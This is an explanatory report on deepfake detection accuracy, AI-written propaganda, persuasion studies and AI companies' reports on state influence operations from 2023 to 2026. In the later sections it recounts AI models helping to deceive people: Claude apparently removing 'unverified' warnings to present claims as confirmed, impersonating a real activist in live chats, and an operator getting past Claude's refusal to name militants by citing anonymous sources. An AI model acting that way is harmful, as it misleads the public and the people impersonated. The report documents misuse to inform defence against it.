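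Newer video generators have made detection harder. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released in 2025 and 2026 to make 2,420 short, silent clips of people speaking, rather than collecting fakes already in circulation. Nine detectors had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on a recent set of face swaps and talking faces. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, so a detector trained on newer material might do better. People also did poorly, spotting 53 percent of the fakes and recognizing 76 percent of the real clips.

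Regular retraining helps. BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, retrains its detector on a steady supply of new fakes from an open competition. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys of BitMind report that the detector reached an AUC of 0.82 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, slightly above the best earlier commercial result. But with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of real videos, it caught only 24 percent of the fakes.

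### When most flagged files are real

Turek had suggested that internet platforms might one day run such tools automatically on everything they show. Most of those files would be real, so even a fairly accurate detector could flag more real files than fakes. For example, if 100 of 100,000 files were fake, a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real files would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 real files. About 2 percent of the flagged files would be fake.

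In general, if p is the share of files that are fake, d the share of fakes caught and f the share of real files wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged files that are fake = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

| Fakes among all files | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 68% |
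| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The second row uses BitMind's video result. The stricter threshold cuts false alarms by four-fifths but misses so many fakes that a flagged file is hardly more likely to be fake than before. The last two rows are closer to the situation of a fact-checker, who looks only at files that somebody already suspects.

The same arithmetic applies to the most impressive figure in Deepfake-Eval-2024: 99 percent of the images that the best commercial detector flagged were fake. But about six in ten of the test images were fake, and the detector caught 71 percent of those. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged around 1 percent of the real images. At those rates, on a platform where 1 image in 1,000 is fake, only about 6 percent of its flags would be right.

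Checking the flagged files with a second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the detector in the first row, the share of fakes among flagged files rises from 2 percent after the first check to about 27 percent after the second, but the two detectors together miss 10 fakes in 100 instead of 5. These figures assume that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same images would often be wrong about the same files, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

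## AI-made propaganda and deception: the reports of 2023 and 2026

Most of the detectors DARPA funded examine pictures and recordings, which are only part of an influence operation. People also have to post the material, argue in the comments and write articles that seem to support it. In September 2023 Defense One reported that Chinese researchers were studying how to give this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report drew on *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0* (2023), a RAND paper by William Marcellino, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues.

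### RAND's forecast for Taiwan

The RAND researchers first argued that China's propagandists are less practiced than Russia's at sounding like the people they want to influence, because China censors its own media and blocks foreign ones. A language model trained on huge amounts of foreign text could write idiomatic posts for them at very little cost. It could also run many false personas to make an opinion few people hold look popular, a trick known as astroturfing. And it could write news articles and research papers to support a false claim, so that a reader who looked the claim up would find several apparent sources.

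The strongest evidence of Chinese interest was the work of Li Bicheng, a researcher whose job was to find military uses for AI. Li had studied social media bots and complained that they were unpersuasive and easy to detect. They wrote badly and couldn't answer simple questions about their supposed lives. By 2023 Li was trying to make a language model use emotion more convincingly. In 2019 Li had also written an article with a researcher from Base 311, a Chinese military unit that Taiwan had just accused of using social media to interfere in an election.

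That is good evidence that people close to the Chinese military wanted such tools, but weaker evidence that they had them. According to the RAND paper, military researchers in China complained that their colleagues would not share the data needed for training. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told reporters that Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024 was the logical next target. He inferred this from China's past conduct, not from specific information.

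The same month, Defense One's *Taiwan is using generative AI to fight Chinese disinfo* described the island's preparations. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, spoke at a conference in Washington about Cofacts, a fact-checking service. Users forward dubious messages to its chatbot, and volunteer editors check them, record their verdicts in a database and reply.

The volunteers were few, and Tang said the other side had far more resources. They had therefore fine-tuned a language model, training an existing one further on their own kind of material, to write clarifications and supply missing context. "So we're no longer outnumbered," Tang said. The model could run on laptops, so the volunteers did not need money from the government or a large company. Tang thought this independence was important for their credibility.

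Tang gave no figures for the model's accuracy. A model can quickly handle repeated versions of an old rumor because the verdict is already in the database, but it is much less useful for a new rumor, which a person still has to investigate. Primer's software for the Air Force and SOCOM had a similar limit.

### The January 2024 election

China-linked groups did use AI before the vote. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) describes a group it calls Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage. On election day the group posted a recording, probably made with AI, in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, appeared to endorse another candidate. Gou had dropped out of the race two months earlier and had made no such statement. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it. The group also used AI-made news anchors to spread false stories about the private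 life of Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most disliked.

Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-made material to try to influence a foreign election. It found little sign that the material had swayed anyone. Lai won with about 40 percent of the vote in a three-way race, though his party lost its majority in the legislature. Neither result measures the propaganda's effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted without it.

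RAND was right about the target and about China using generative AI. But its paper was mostly about text, while the best-documented fakes were recordings and videos. The personas may never have appeared in large numbers, or they may have done so without anyone noticing, since a well-written comment shows few signs of its origin.

### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. The documents describe a system much like the one RAND had predicted. It collects social media posts, builds profiles of the people who wrote them, and uses a language model to write messages suited to each profile. It sends these messages through personas that adapt during a conversation. According to the Vanderbilt researchers, GoLaxy had been active in Hong Kong and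 before Taiwan's 2024 election, and had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress.

GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing psychological profiling. Its documents are better evidence than RAND had because they come from inside a company building the tools. But a company's account of its own product is partly a sales pitch, and a file on a member of Congress doesn't show that anyone used it. The documents also don't show how many Taiwanese voters saw GoLaxy's messages or believed them.

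The Vanderbilt team has since raised a broader concern about freely available Chinese AI. Its 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation*, predicts that China's largest influence operation will be one that the rest of the world downloads. The GoLaxy documents cannot confirm this forecast.

### Does AI-made propaganda persuade people?

In September 2024, officials from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that generative AI was a "malign influence accelerant" but not yet a revolutionary tool. They said a foreign government would have to either get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught or build a good model of its own, and then get the results in front of the right audience. They believed foreign governments were behind on all three.

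The AI companies' early findings were similar. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped five campaigns: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation's material spreads.

Experiments give a different impression because they measure the effect on people who read the material. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao and colleagues took real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new articles making the same points. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24 percent agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of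 those who read the GPT-3 versions.

So even an old model was almost as persuasive as the human propagandists. But the researchers showed people the articles and asked for their opinions immediately afterward. Outside the study, most people would never have opened the articles, and some of those persuaded would soon have forgotten them.

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a fake American news site with Russian links that began in September 2023 to use GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site's output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects, while survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. This fits the intelligence agencies' word "accelerant", since the operators got more articles for the same effort.

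Conversations with AI may be more persuasive than articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model changed people's political opinions considerably more than reading a short message it had written. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would matter little to a propagandist. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, while a bot on social media first has to get a stranger to reply.

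### Admiral Bradley's warning

By August 2026 Tucker was reporting on a different audience for deception, military commanders and the politicians above them. Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of SOCOM, told a special operations conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Defense One, Bradley said this doubt would affect operations and the United States' ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack.

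The headline says that AI-enabled deception "raises chances of large conflict." None of Bradley's quoted remarks goes that far, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Suppose a navy fires on an ally's ship and a video of the attack appears online:

1. The attacker says the video is fake and releases one that shows the ally firing first.
2. Each allied government has to decide which video to believe, and some wait for their own experts.
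3. The allies put off a joint response, or make a weak one.
4. The attacker concludes that they would be just as slow to respond to something bigger.

A simple model shows how the last step could lead to war. Let G be what an aggressor gains if the allies do not respond together, L what it loses if they do, and p its estimate of the chance that they will. Attacking looks worthwhile when

(1 − p) · G > p · L, or p < G / (G + L)

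If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the threshold is 25 percent. An aggressor would attack if it put the chance of a joint response at 20 percent, but not at 30 percent. Modest doubt among the allies could therefore matter a great deal, but only when the aggressor is already close to the threshold.

Doubt can also prevent a war, because a commander who distrusts digital information is less likely to retaliate over a forged video. The danger Bradley described is greatest when leaders need to act quickly on true information.

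Bradley's remedy was to expose hostile behavior early and credibly. The United States tried this in February 2022, when officials announced that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman would not provide any, to protect the source. The invasion three weeks later suggested that the broader warning was sound, but at the time the public had only the government's word. Early exposure depends on trust, which Bradley complained was declining.

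The report contains little direct evidence of harm to operations. Bradley's own example was a set of deepfakes that SOCOM staff had made as a prank, which outsiders probably couldn't have told from real recordings. Bradley also said that better intelligence-sharing, which AI is speeding up, made possible the rescue of an F-15 pilot behind enemy lines that April. But a commander who relies on thousands of automatically combined data sources has more to lose if someone tampers with them. Probasco (2026) likewise argues in *The Data Is the Target* that AI analysis makes corrupting an enemy's data a plausible military strategy.

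### The offices that used to watch

The sharpest criticism in the August report came from a former State Department intelligence official, whom Defense One did not name. The official said the Trump administration had given up the means of detecting foreign influence and that "we are largely flying blind." The official cited the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the director of national intelligence, and added that analysts elsewhere in government had concluded that reporting on the subject would not help their careers.

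Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's counter-disinformation office that April and said it had worked to censor Americans. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant and accusing the previous administration of using it to justify suppressing speech.

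The administration's case rests mainly on free speech and duplication. That doesn't answer the former official's point about detection, since an office can identify a Russian operation without asking anyone to remove an American's post. It is harder to judge whether the government is "flying blind," because other agencies may still do some of this work in secret.

### Russian propaganda written with American AI

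In *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, published on September 11, 2026, Tucker reported that AI companies were warning about Russian misuse of their products and that the administration wasn't acting on the warnings. One of the warnings he had in mind was probably Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published the day before. It covers cyberattacks, weapons development and influence operations. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used the company's Claude models in a hacking campaign that stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

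Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media, including RT, Sputnik and the news agency RIA Novosti. One account belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who had Claude turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Telegram and RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, so a single story seemed to have several independent sources. The user also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's election in September 2025.

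An employee of another state outlet used Claude for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which aired. In one of the Russian cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic could match only some of Claude's output to published material. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views. If each view came from a different person, and the post was as persuasive as the GPT-3 articles in Goldstein's experiment, it would have changed about 380 people's minds, at least briefly. RT's broadcasts reach far more people, but they already did before Claude existed.

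A separate Russian operation in the Central African Republic worked through a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in the capital, Bangui, in 2017. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts and manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to Russia and the country's president, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. It refused a request to name real people as militants in order to get the security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead.

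OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's website, which ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. AI played a small part in the rest of the operation. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

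In October, OpenAI announced its first high-impact cases. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, it released another in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny.

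| Operation | Main use of AI or output | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | Batches of 50 "grassroots" posts | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a false institute | 3, lower end |
| Radio station in Bangui (Russia) | Scripts, contracts and staff ratings | 4 |
| False journalists writing on the Iran war (Iran) | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets | 4 |
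| Social Research Center (Russia) | False think tank leader, reports and audio | 5 |

The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the false Iranian journalists but scored two points lower, because hardly anyone visited its websites. The operations at the bottom of the table used a real radio station, real editors or real local staff. This supports the intelligence agencies' 2024 view that distribution is a major obstacle, and shows that some operators have since found ways to overcome it. But the scale measures how widely material spreads, not whether people believed it. Many of the Iranian articles drew few comments or reactions.

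These cases cannot show how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no overall figures. Low scores can also understate the danger, since the companies stopped some operations before they built an audience.

Anthropic's nine influence cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. None came from China, the country at the center of the 2023 report. The cases bear out a warning by Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, whom Defense One quoted in 2023. She expected cheap commercial tools to draw in governments and groups that had not previously posed this kind of threat. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" produced at least 300 false stories.

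One of the nine also achieved what Li Bicheng had wanted, a bot that could pass for a particular person. Users linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations in that person's name. As far as Anthropic knows, the activist's contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

Companies can ban accounts only on models that they run themselves. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes CopyCop, a network led by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive. CopyCop has filled more than 300 fake news sites using altered versions of Llama 3. It runs these models itself, since Meta released Llama 3 for anyone to download, so Meta has no account to close. Governments have other tools, such as sanctions. GZERO Media's *Questions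 remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* reports that at the end of 2024 the Biden administration's Treasury Department sanctioned a Moscow center that was linked to Russian military intelligence and had its own AI server and about 100 fake news sites.

The Trump administration does not appear to have replied publicly to the companies' findings on Russian propaganda. Four days after Tucker's article, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the industry's warnings about AI in general. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, but what they did with it is not public, so Tucker's charge of inaction is plausible but hard to check.

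Russian operators may not even need an account to benefit from American AI. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and chatbots from Google and Microsoft repeated some of its false claims, according to Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that a chatbot's answer can give a false story more credibility than any social media post could. RAND had expected propagandists to write supporting articles for readers who looked a claim up, but in this case the chatbots' answers provided the support.
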